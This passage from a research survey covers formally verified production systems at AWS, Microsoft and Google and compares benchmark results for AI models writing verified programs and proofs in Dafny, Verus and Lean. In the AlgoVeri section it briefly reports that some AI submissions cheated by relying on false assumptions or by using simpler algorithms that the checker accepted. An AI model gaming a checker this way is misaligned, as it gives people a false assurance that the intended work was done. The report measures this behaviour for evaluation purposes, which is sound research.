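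AWS runs Python generated from the Lean code. A translator converts each sampler to Dafny, and Dafny's compiler turns the result into Python. Nobody has proved either translation correct, though the team ran a statistical test on the output. The theorems also assume that the operating system supplies truly random bytes, and they don't rule out timing leaks.

AWS has deployed only the samplers from SampCert, which also includes verified versions of whole queries, such as histograms. AWS's existing queries are part of a highly optimized database and would be harder to replace. Customers therefore still run unverified queries, which use the verified samplers to generate noise. If a query adds too little noise, the privacy guarantee fails even though the sampler is correct. De Medeiros and colleagues report no use of AI in the proofs.

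### SymCrypt: translating Rust into Lean

Microsoft is proving theorems about Rust code, an approach the Cedar team rejected. It is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where engineers can prove that the code does what it should.

The translation works because of Rust's ownership rules. In most languages, a function that changes a value in memory may affect any other part of the program that uses the same memory, and a proof has to account for this. Rust guarantees that while one part of a program can change a value, no other part can use it. Aeneas can therefore replace the change with an ordinary mathematical function, so the proof doesn't have to deal with memory. For example, a Rust function that adds 1 to a number in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old number and returns either the new number or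 an error if the new number would be too big.

De Moura describes how Microsoft divides the work between software engineers, who maintain the Rust code and don't have to write it in any special way, and proof engineers, who maintain the theorems. Whenever the Rust changes, an automatic process translates it again and reruns the proofs, so a change that breaks a theorem shows up at once. This matters for cryptography, where engineers often rewrite code to suit new processors.

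The theorems therefore apply to the production code, which is an advance on Cedar. They still depend on Aeneas and the Rust compiler both translating the code correctly, and Aeneas covers only safe Rust.

It is hard to judge how far the work has got, because de Moura gives no count of verified functions or hours of work. He quotes Son Ho of Microsoft as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," but it is unclear whether this holds for the whole library, and as Lean's chief architect de Moura has a reason to pick encouraging quotations. He doesn't say whether AI wrote any of the SymCrypt proofs. Aeneas is also part of the plan to verify the Signal messaging app, which a later section covers.

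Google's tool Anneal is for verifying unsafe Rust, in which programmers take over some of the safety checks from the compiler. De Moura says unsafe Rust accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. Developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their code, and Anneal uses Aeneas to check them. For operations that Aeneas can't analyze, the developer describes what the operation does and Lean accepts the description as an axiom, so a mistake in that description would undermine the proof. According to the Lean team's presentation, Google designed Anneal for AI agents, and its Antigravity coding tool has written some unsafe Rust and proved it sound. This was a demonstration, and the Lean team doesn't claim that the code is in use.

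### The AWS authorization engine

AWS has another authorization engine, older than Cedar, that decides whether to allow requests to its own services. Together, more than 200 services call it over a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, a 2025 conference paper by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon replaced the old engine, AuthV1, with AuthV2, a verified engine written in Dafny.

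AuthV1 was a Java program that had been running for about ten years. It worked, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure a change wouldn't accidentally affect a customer. They wanted a new engine that made exactly the same decisions and was safer to modify.

They first had to work out a specification of AuthV1 from its code and documentation. They made the specification executable so that they could compare it with AuthV1 on random inputs. This revealed 13 differences. They also proved 52 properties they expected the specification to have, such as that a rule denying access always overrides one allowing it.

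Next they wrote an efficient implementation in Dafny and proved that it always gives the same answer as the specification. One function checks whether a name matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. The specification does this in a few lines but can take exponential time. The implementation takes quadratic time and has 220 lines, half of which are only for the proof.

The proofs were fragile. A small change in the code or the tools can make the SMT solver fail on a formula that it used to prove. Most changes broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs sturdier by hiding definitions that the solver didn't need and spelling out more of the steps, which cut the number of fragile conditions from 41 to 4. In one module, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100.

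AuthV2 had to run as Java, and Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was slow and hard to read. The team built a new compiler that produces Java resembling handwritten code, so engineers who knew AuthV1 but not Dafny could review it. Nobody has proved this compiler correct. The team tested it by comparing its output with that of the standard compiler on random programs, which exposed several bugs.

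Finally, throughout 2023, the team ran AuthV2 alongside AuthV1 on real requests while AuthV1 still made the decisions, gradually increasing the share of requests from 0.1% to 100%. This revealed seven more differences, all due to mistakes or omissions in the specification. For example, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, thinking milliseconds wouldn't matter in a system where changes take seconds to spread. But AuthV1 used them, and they occasionally changed its decision.

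After eight rounds of this, the engines gave the same answers on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion a second. AuthV2 replaced AuthV1 in early 2024. The team kept AuthV1 running in the background for another month, found no differences, and turned it off. AuthV2 takes 65% less time per request on average.

The proof covers the Dafny implementation and assumes that the Java libraries behave as the team described them in about 1,500 lines of Dafny. The evidence that the compiler is correct and that the implementation matches AuthV1 comes only from testing. Chakarov and colleagues don't mention using AI.

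### What the proofs cost

| System | What the proofs are about | Specification and proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | A C compiler | 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler | 3 person-years |
| seL4 | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 20 person-years |
| Cedar | A Lean model of 1,673 lines | 5,714 lines of proof | 18 person-days for the validator theorem |
| SampCert | Samplers and queries in Lean | Over 12,000 lines of proof | Not given |
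| AuthV2 | 2,751 lines of Dafny | 13,127 lines, including the library assumptions | Four years; person-years not given |

The figure of 18 person-days comes from de Moura. It is the most striking in the table and the easiest to misuse, because the theorem is about a 532-line model of the validator, and the team had already modelled Cedar in Dafny, which probably helped. It does show that proofs about a small, clean model could take little effort without any reported help from AI. If a project reports that an AI system proved something similar in a few days, it has saved much less effort than a comparison with seL4 would suggest.

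AuthV2 is the best guide to how much effort AI could save on a whole project. Chakarov and colleagues say a third of the effort went into the specification, implementation and proofs, a third into the compiler, and a third into testing. Even if AI had written every proof, well over two-thirds of the work would have remained. AI can also help with compilers and tests, but a proof checker can't catch the mistakes AI makes there unless somebody also verifies the compiler.

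### What these deployments can show

AuthV2 shows that verified code can be fast enough for heavy use, which had long been doubted. Verification isn't necessarily what made it fast, because AuthV2 was also a complete rewrite of a ten-year-old program by people who cared about speed. A careful rewrite in Java might also have been faster than AuthV1. The proofs did let the team optimize aggressively, and none of the optimizations changed a decision.

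It is much harder to tell whether verification made any of these systems more secure. Amazon didn't build an unverified version of AuthV2 with the same engineers, reviews and year of testing on real requests, and no one built such a version of the other systems either. AuthV1, the unverified engine, can't serve as the control because the team designed AuthV2 to copy it. By the time AuthV2 launched, the two engines had given the same answer on every one of 10¹⁵ requests, so AuthV1 was just as correct as far as anyone could observe.

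The companies also chose components that suit verification. An authorizer or a sampler is small, does one well-defined job, and is worth a lot of effort because a mistake could expose many customers. De Medeiros and colleagues say that AWS deployed the samplers first because they have a simple interface and because similar code had caused privacy failures before. Unlike new software, AuthV2 also had a working predecessor, AuthV1, which the team could use to find errors in the specification. Testing against AuthV1 found 20 differences, and without it the team could have proved AuthV2 correct with all of them still in it.

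The purpose of the AuthV2 project was to make changes safely, so any benefit from verification should appear in the changes made since 2024. Chakarov and colleagues say they now make changes quickly and with confidence. Comparing how often changes to each engine have gone wrong would test this, but they don't report those figures.

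## Benchmark experiments on AI-written verified code

Most of the teams in the previous section don't mention using AI for their proofs. The evidence that AI can write such proofs comes mainly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A proof checker does most of the marking, so the scores depend less on human judgement than those of many other AI benchmarks. But the scores vary enormously with how much of the work the model has to do.

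### What the model has to write

In a proof-only task, the model receives a specification and a finished program, and writes the proof. In a program-and-proof task, it receives only the specification, and writes the program and the proof. In a plain-language task, it receives a description in English, and writes the specification, the program and the proof. Plain-language tasks most resemble ordinary programming, but they are hard to grade because a proof checker can't verify that the specification matches the description.

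| Benchmark | Tasks | Language | Source of the tasks | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | Dafny | Older benchmarks and GitHub | Proof |
| Vericoding benchmark | 12,504 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Older benchmarks, coding exercises, library documentation | Program and proof |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Dafny, Verus, Lean | Textbook algorithms | Program and proof |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | Lean | Open-source libraries | Program and proof |
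| VERINA | 189 | Lean | Introductory and medium-level coding problems | Specification, program and proof |
| CLEVER | 161 | Lean | HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises | Specification, program and proof |
| VeriBench | 113 | Lean | Python code with its documentation | Specification, program and proof |
| VerifyThisBench | 481 | Dafny, Why3 and others | Verification competitions | Specification, program and proof |

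Researchers can make VERINA or CLEVER easier by giving the model the specification, or both the specification and the program. Most of the experiments below do this, so two VERINA scores may come from quite different tasks.

### The vericoding benchmark

The largest collection, from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025), contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from older benchmarks, and language models wrote others from English descriptions or Python code. Models then translated many of them from one verification language to another.

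Nine off-the-shelf models each had five attempts at each task (ten on the hardest set) and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest individual success rate in Dafny (67.5%), and GPT-5 had the highest in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%).

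The models faced different tasks in Dafny and Lean, so their roughly threefold higher success rate in Dafny doesn't show that Dafny is three times as easy for AI. About a quarter of the Lean tasks used the `mvcgen` method, which was so new that the models had probably seen few examples of it. The models solved 7.6% of these tasks, compared with 77.9% of the Dafny versions. Without them, the Lean figure would be about 33%. The Lean figure also excludes 4,006 tasks that Bursuc and colleagues reported separately because the specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

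Translation also changed the tasks. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The specifications for BigNum, a set of tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers, were originally in Dafny, and some of the Verus versions differ in meaning from the originals. A Verus task may therefore be much easier or harder to prove than the Dafny task with the same name.

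Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in about 14 months, but the earlier figure is for one model, Claude 3 Opus, and the later one is for seven models combined. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%, which is still a big improvement.

Adding an English description to the formal specification didn't help. On the VERINA tasks, average scores were slightly lower with the description, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models could already write the programs easily, and usually failed on the proofs.

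### The same algorithms in three languages

AlgoVeri, the benchmark of textbook algorithms from the first section, gives a fairer comparison because Zhao and colleagues had experts write matching specifications by hand in all three languages. The tasks are also harder. For example, a model might have to implement a red-black tree (a search tree that rearranges itself to stay balanced) and prove that the whole tree is still balanced after an insertion.

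In the table below, the first percentage in each cell is the share of submissions the checker accepted. The second is the share that also passed review by a language model judge, which screened for cheating and for programs that didn't use the intended algorithm.

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | One run, 8 rounds | 49% / 43% | 14% / 12% | 23% / 12% |
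| Gemini 3 Flash | One run, 15 rounds | 56% / 40% | 26% / 25% | 9% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ten runs, 15 rounds each | 44% / 29% | 13% / 10% | 26% / 14% |

All three models did much better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean, so translation alone does not explain Dafny's lead in the vericoding benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash did three times as well in Verus as in Lean, but GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both, and GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Lean because Zhao and colleagues kept the specifications the same across languages, which sometimes meant avoiding the recursive definitions that a Lean user would naturally choose.

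The gap between the two percentages is worrying. Some submissions relied on a false assumption. Others met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the task required. For example, models implemented union-find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, without path compression, a technique that makes it fast. The checker accepted the result because the specification didn't set any requirement for speed. The judge is a language model, so its verdicts are less reliable than the checker's.

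Zhao and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash fixed its syntax errors in Dafny within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that don't exist. Much of the difference between languages therefore seems to come from how proficient the model is in each one, and better models or a search tool could reduce it.

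Repeated repair helped some models much more than others. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds and did no better than with the same number of independent attempts.

### The latest scores on VERINA and CLEVER

Scores in Lean have risen very quickly since then. The next table compares the experiments already described with three from 2026. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis from May, tested GPT-5.4 on part of the vericoding benchmark. *P³*, from August, describes a system that plans the program and proof together. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, present CoCo-Prover, which sends different parts of a proof to different AI agents. (The two Yaos are different people.)

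| Experiment | What the model wrote | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | Program and proof | 15.3% | 3.7% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex | Program and proof | – | – | 11.7% |
| Yao, GPT-5.4 | Program and proof | 96.3% | – | – |
| *P³*, best model | Program and proof, using a stated algorithm | 77.2% | – | 48.1% |
| Yao and colleagues, best model | Proof only | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

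The most useful comparison is between two scores for writing both the program and the proof on the VERINA tasks in the vericoding benchmark, 15.3% in September 2025 and 96.3% in May 2026. The tasks were the same, but GPT-5.4, which achieved the later score, had many more attempts and better tools.

The 77.2% score, from a newer model, GPT-5.5, seems to contradict this. The gap is probably due in part to the instruction that *P³* adds to each task, such as a required algorithm or a limit on running time. A program that satisfied the specification but ignored the instruction counted as a failure. The time limits and tools also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap the instruction explains.

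CoCo-Prover's scores are for an easier task, because it was given the programs to verify. VERINA supplies these programs, but CLEVER and AlgoVeri don't, so Yao and colleagues had another model write them and then checked them by hand against the specifications. A slow, simple program can pass that check and may be much easier to verify than the textbook algorithm, so the 93.5% score on AlgoVeri is weak evidence of whether AI could produce verified versions of the intended algorithms.

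Companies have also announced high scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Harmonic saying that its Aristotle system reached 96.8% on VERINA's proofs. Logical Intelligence claimed in May 2026 that its prover, Aleph, had reached 100% on VERINA and 94% on VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs from existing Lean software projects. The VERINA score is believable if Aleph wrote only the proofs, since CoCo-Prover has reached the same score. None of the experiments in the table used VeriSoftBench, so they can't be used to check the 94%.

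*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER are defective. A prover that scores 100% on VERINA has therefore proved some programs correct against defective specifications.

### More attempts, and tree search

Yao's thesis shows how much a score depends on the way researchers run the model. Yao chose 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark and first repeated the original procedure, with five attempts per task and the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025.

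Yao then let the model reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts in view, and search Mathlib for useful lemmas. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model per task, and 95.0% with 50. Yao made the three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices, or 15 cents per task, not counting the cost of rereading earlier text.

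Next, Yao tried to do better with tree search, in which a system keeps several partial attempts and repeatedly chooses one to extend. AlphaProof and other mathematical systems use tree search over small proof steps, but Yao's version branched over whole strategies. A parent agent suggested different approaches to several subagents, which worked on them separately and reported back. This was meant to let the system abandon a bad approach for another, where a single agent might stick with it.

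| Design, with GPT-5.4 and 50 calls per task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Single agent, no tree | 95.0% |
| Tree: subagents inherit the partial proof | 67.8% |
| Tree: resumed subagents keep their full history, new ones start afresh | 81.8% |
| Tree: new subagents can inherit a full history too | 88.2% |

The first tree did badly because its subagents had no record of what earlier ones had looked up. They made 11.5 searches for every proof they submitted, compared with 5.3 for the single agent in its first ten turns. Giving them the earlier history fixed much of this, because the failed attempts and lemma searches were more useful than the partial proof.

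Even the best tree solved fewer tasks than the single agent, though it used tokens (pieces of text) more efficiently on hard tasks when few calls were allowed. On BigNum, it solved 35.5% of tasks using 72,000 tokens per task, while the single agent solved 32.3% using 94,000. With more calls, the single agent solved 87.1%, compared with 72.6% for the tree. Yao suggests that some proofs need long, uninterrupted work on one approach, and that every decision by the parent risks interrupting it.

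### Planning the program and the proof together

The usual approach is to write a program and then try to prove it correct. But two programs that do the same thing can need very different proofs. *P³* gives the example of finding the largest number in a list.

One program finds the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest, which it finds by calling itself. The proof follows the same steps, showing that if the program is correct for the rest of the list, it is correct for the whole list.

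Another program starts with the first number, goes through the rest, and remembers the largest number so far. This is shorter, and many programmers would prefer it. But induction on the original claim fails, because the remembered number changes at every step. The proof needs a more general lemma, covering any starting number a and any list ys. If r is the result of running the loop on ys starting from a, then

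r ∈ a :: ys, and z ≤ r for every z ∈ a :: ys,

where a :: ys is the list ys with a added at the front. A model that writes the loop first might discover that it needs this lemma only after several failed proofs.

In the P³ system, the model first sketches several possible programs and their proofs, including any lemmas the proofs need. It picks the sketch that seems to require the least proof work, then writes the code. If the proof later needs a lemma that wasn't in the sketch, the model makes a new plan.

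To test whether planning the proof matters, or whether any plan would help, the experiments include a version that plans only the program. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.7:

| Benchmark | Program first, then proof | Plan for the program only | Plan for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

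Joint planning beat planning only the program by 3.3 to 8.3 percentage points. On AlgoVeri the gap is only two or three tasks, and each system had just one run, so chance could easily explain it. More convincingly, joint planning beat both of the main alternatives, with or without the program-first instruction, for all four models on all three benchmarks. On the most expensive quarter of the tasks, it cost 3% to 40% less than the cheaper alternative.

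In *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026), a model wrote four versions of a program in the verification tool Why3 for each of 73 tasks, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. About 53% of the 292 programs passed verification. The most successful type of program passed for 44 tasks, and at least one of the four versions passed for 49. So a program's structure does affect whether a model can verify it, but writing all four versions gained only five tasks over always using the most successful type.

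### Sending each goal to a suitable agent

A proof about a program usually breaks into many smaller goals. Most are routine, such as showing that an index stays in range, and only a few need insight, so using an expensive model for all of them wastes money.

CoCo-Prover keeps a record of the open goals and of which lemmas each one depends on. At each step, a language model called the router chooses some of the goals, decides how to tackle them, and sets a limit on the effort. It has four options:

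- Run Lean's automatic tactics, which costs nothing in model calls.
- Have an agent write a proof.
- Have an agent propose a lemma that could help with several goals.
- Have an agent work out why an attempt failed, and go back to an earlier point if necessary.

A lemma that takes a lot of work to prove can still minimize the total work if several proofs use it. The router also revises its rules based on which choices succeed. For instance, if proof-writing keeps failing on one type of goal, the router can start requesting a lemma instead.

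Yao and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version on 30 problems with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They averaged the complete system's cost over three runs.

| Version | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 30 | $111 |
| Fixed order of agents instead of a router | 29 | $155 |
| No automatic tactics | 29 | $117 |
| No agent for proposing lemmas | 27 | $157 |

The router clearly saved money here, but a difference of one problem in 30 is no evidence that it solves more. The lemma agent helped save money and solve more problems. The automatic tactics saved a little money on CLEVER and VERINA but raised the cost on AlgoVeri because they split hard goals into unhelpful pieces.

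On CLEVER problems that both systems solved with GPT-5.6 Terra, CoCo-Prover cost 31% less than Humanize, the strongest competing prover, but on AlgoVeri it cost only 1% less. CoCo-Prover made much more difference to a weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 58% of VERINA as an ordinary coding agent and 100% inside CoCo-Prover, at about 42 cents per problem.

CoCo-Prover's advantage was greatest on Vero, a benchmark of proofs from whole code repositories, where many goals share definitions and lemmas. It solved 26 of 43 tasks with its best model, while ordinary coding agents solved at most three. Yao and colleagues didn't test Humanize on Vero because Humanize proves one self-contained theorem at a time. The result therefore shows that having some way to organize the work helps a lot on larger tasks, but not that CoCo-Prover's way is the best.

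### Contamination, size and supplied specifications

Models may have seen some of these tasks or their solutions during training. HumanEval has been public since 2021, textbook algorithms for much longer, and some of DafnyBench comes from GitHub. Bursuc and colleagues wrote or translated 6,174 new specifications, but these have also been public since 2025.

BigNum gives some reason to think that memorization isn't the main explanation for the high scores. It uses tasks written from scratch, and GPT-5.4 solved only 20 of the 62 within 20 calls per task, then another 22 in the next ten calls. A model that remembered the answers would probably have produced them sooner. This is only one set of tasks, though, and a better test would use specifications that had been kept private.

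The tasks are also small. Bursuc and colleagues say that theirs typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, whereas Amazon's AuthV2 has thousands. Lean4Commit0 is a little closer to real software. Each of its tasks is based on an open-source library and has about five functions, and some of the theorems connect several functions. One task comes from Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote computers. In this task, if a program stores a setting at a low priority and then at a high one, looking it up must return the high-priority value. Proving this requires reasoning about the storing and lookup functions together.

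The best result on Lean4Commit0 was 22.2%, from the same system and model that solved 74.6% of VERINA. VERINA scores rose quickly, so the Lean4Commit0 result could also improve within months. But the gap suggests that a high score on single functions is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a library, let alone a complete product.

Nearly all these experiments also supplied the specification. An exception is LeetProof, a system by Feng and colleagues that writes a specification from an English description and tests it before writing any code. For each example input, it checks that the specification allows the expected output and searches at random for any other output the specification allows. In one case, a function was supposed to return true exactly when an array was a rotation of a sorted array. The draft specification required only that the array have this property if the function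 returned true. Testing showed that the specification allowed "false" for any array, so a program that always returned false would have passed.

LeetProof's specifications were correct for 97.4% of VERINA's problems, but these problems are short and usually have one right answer. The test for alternative outputs would wrongly reject a good specification that allows several, such as one for linear search that accepts either position when the key occurs twice. None of these benchmarks includes recovering a specification from existing code, which a company replacing an old system may have to do, as Amazon did for AuthV2.

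## Whether skill in proving mathematics carries over to software

Most of the highest scores in the previous section are for proofs in Lean, which AI systems also use to prove mathematical theorems. A system that is good at mathematics in Lean can already write the syntax and use the tactics needed for software proofs, and it gets error messages from the same checker. Induction on a list, for example, works the same way in a textbook proof as in a proof about a payroll program. If the skill carries over, progress in AI for mathematics also improves software verification.

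Progress in proving mathematics could carry over to software in three ways. Training on mathematical proofs could make a model better at proofs about programs. Proofs about programs could use theorems from Mathlib. Or people who verify software could use tools and search methods developed for mathematics.

### How the proofs differ

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It takes one line to state, but its proof is very long. A theorem about a program usually has a long statement because it includes the program and its specification, and the statement changes whenever somebody edits either one. Most of the proof consists of easy cases. Yao and colleagues point out that the few hard steps tend to be finding the right loop invariant or a general enough induction hypothesis.

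*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the one number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The program defines a helper function, `filterlist`, which collects all the copies of a given number. Lean's libraries contain many facts about counting the elements of a list, but none about `filterlist`, because it exists only in this program. The proof therefore starts with a lemma that the length of `filterlist`'s result equals the library's count. None of the proof is deep, but it needs five more lemmas and over 130 lines in total.

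Li and colleagues give two other reasons why mathematical skill might not transfer. First, textbooks and online discussions explain how to prove theorems, but almost nobody writes about how to prove programs correct, so models have little to learn from. Second, mathematical proofs often rely on tactics for equations and inequalities, while proofs about programs more often need induction and general automation such as `grind`.

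They also found a way to measure part of the difference. They count the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for every" and "length", as a rough guide to how hard it is to prove. A good plan breaks a theorem into lemmas with lower counts. If the theorem G has count d(G) and the lemmas have counts d(L₁), …, d(Lₖ), the plan's score is

r = max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T · log Σ exp(d(Lᵢ)/T).

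D is a smoothed version of the largest count among the lemmas, and T controls the smoothing. In the example, the theorem's count is 18 and one plan has two lemmas with counts of 7 and 8, so the plan's score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. A plan scores zero if the lemmas don't imply the theorem, or if random testing finds a counterexample to one of them.

Li and colleagues then calculated r for human-written plans. It was positive for 9 of 14 program-correctness theorems from CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, and zero for all ten theorems from Mathlib. In other words, breaking up a claim about a program often gives simpler claims, while the lemmas behind a mathematical theorem tend to be at least as complicated to state as the theorem. The sample is small. Eight CSLib theorems on more abstract subjects, such as type systems, also scored zero, so the difference seems to come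 from program specifications rather than computer science in general.

### Mathematics-trained and code-trained provers on the same tasks

Li and colleagues trained Goedel-Code-Prover, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on proofs about programs. They started with about 5,000 programming exercises and used GPT-5.2 to turn each one into a Lean program with a specification. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then produced 281,000 examples of planning lemmas and 151,000 examples of proving them. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen 3 model on these examples, and then by reinforcement learning with r as the reward for a plan.

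Li and colleagues compared the result with five general models and with four provers trained mainly on mathematics, the largest of which has 671 billion parameters. Each model had to write a proof for a given program and specification.

| Prover | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models (range of five) | 10.6–19.6% | 11.2–23.6% | 5.2–18.2% |
| Mathematics-trained provers (range of four) | 15.9–24.3% | 23.0–25.5% | 19.5–23.4% |
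| Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% | 54.0% | 62.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that methods from mathematics do not transfer directly to code. But the mathematics-trained provers did slightly better than the general models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro. On AlgoVeri, the worst of these provers beat the best general model. This suggests that mathematical training helps a little with software.

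Results on NTP4VC, a benchmark of verification conditions from C and Why3 programs, follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) quotes earlier results in which specialized provers solved 2.2% to 3.0% of the tasks and general models solved at most 1.7%, with eight attempts at each task.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of mathematical training, because the provers and the general models differ in many other ways. Comparing a prover with the same model before its mathematical training would be much more informative.

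The code-trained prover's big lead is also hard to interpret. The other systems had 128 independent attempts per task and didn't see the checker's errors between attempts. Goedel-Code-Prover had 32 runs, each with up to 128 rounds of planning and up to 128 rounds of proving and repair for each lemma. With a single run, it solved 29.1% of VERINA.

Li and colleagues also swapped in other models for the two parts of the work, which gives some idea of how much the training contributed:

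| Model that plans the lemmas | Model that proves them | VERINA |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole proof at once) | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Planning lemmas first and repairing the proofs raised the score by about 35 percentage points without special training. Using the trained model for both parts added another 14 points. The open model GPT-OSS-120B also improved, from 20.1% to 44.9%, when Li and colleagues ran it in the same system without training it. So most of the lead probably comes from the search method. Reinforcement learning contributed only 1 to 3 points. The training as a whole may have done more than the table suggests, since it brought Qwen 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, above the much larger models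 that supplied its examples. But Li and colleagues don't report how Qwen 3 performed before training.

In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) generated 2,751 verified Dafny programs from programming-contest problems and turned them into about 19,000 training examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 32.4% of DafnyBench before training on these examples and 56.9% afterwards. On a benchmark that requires whole verified programs, its score rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. Training on proofs about programs therefore helps a small model with such proofs. The experiment had no comparison model trained on mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the same number of mathematical examples would have done nearly as well.

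### One general model on mathematics and software

By October 2026, a general model could do nearly all of these tasks without extra training. Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, built the system EasyProver around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An agent working on a proof can start other agents to try different approaches or prove a lemma. Each has its own working memory and returns only what it found, so its failed attempts don't clutter the first agent's memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

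EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from the Putnam university mathematics competition, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. On software benchmarks, it proved or disproved 597 of NTP4VC's 600 tasks, including nine whose statements were false, and every task in VERINA and AlgoVeri. It did less well on CLEVER, where it proved or disproved 113 of the 143 tasks that worked with its version of Lean.

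A simpler system is enough for most of these tasks. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra an ordinary coding agent with Lean and a search tool, and it proved 87.3% of VERINA and 85.3% of the first 300 tasks in NTP4VC. A few months earlier, the best mathematics-trained prover in Li and colleagues' experiment had proved about a quarter of VERINA.

Ganguly and colleagues made a harder benchmark, AEGIS, because the existing ones had become too easy for EasyProver. One agent writes Rust solutions to exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Aeneas, the tool that Microsoft uses for SymCrypt, translates each solution into Lean, and the pipeline checks that both versions give the same outputs on test inputs. A second agent writes statements about the Lean version, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute them.

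These statements are about code that runs on a real machine, where any addition could overflow and any array access could be out of range. The proof has to show that neither happens, even when it makes no difference to the mathematical answer. The translation turns a Rust loop into two Lean functions that pass the changing variables back and forth. When the program changes one element of an array, the translation produces a function that rebuilds the whole array, and the proof has to show that the other elements stay the same.

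EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%). It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%), the kind closest to the specifications in earlier sections. Even for LeetCode's "easy" exercises, it proved only two-thirds of the statements. A system that can solve every problem in a mathematical olympiad still fails to prove many claims about programs that a student could write.

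That contrast suggests that mathematical skill is a poor guide to skill with real code, but other factors may explain part of the contrast. EasyProver had only 30 minutes per statement. An AI agent wrote the statements, so some of the 943 that EasyProver left unresolved may be false. Fable 5 may also have seen solutions to old Putnam problems during training, whereas the AEGIS statements are new.

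### Axiom's claim

Axiom Math, a Palo Alto company that began by building AI for mathematics, claims that skill in proving mathematics carries over to software. Its system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, eight of them by the time the competition ended. In March 2026, *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Axiom had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. The company said its technology had learned from mathematical proofs and then scored highly on a standard test of code verification.

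The details of Axiom's VERINA result come mostly from interviews and investors. The technology newsletter Latent Space quotes Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, as saying it scored 187 out of 189 on the benchmark's proofs, and adds that Axiom has officially published no benchmark result except the Putnam one. Menlo Ventures, which invested in Axiom, says the model had no training on software engineering, computers or code, "only logic". Madrona, another investor, gives the score as 98.93%, compared with 11% to 12% for "leading alternatives", in *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*. The papers that Axiom Math lists for August to October 2026 are all about mathematics.

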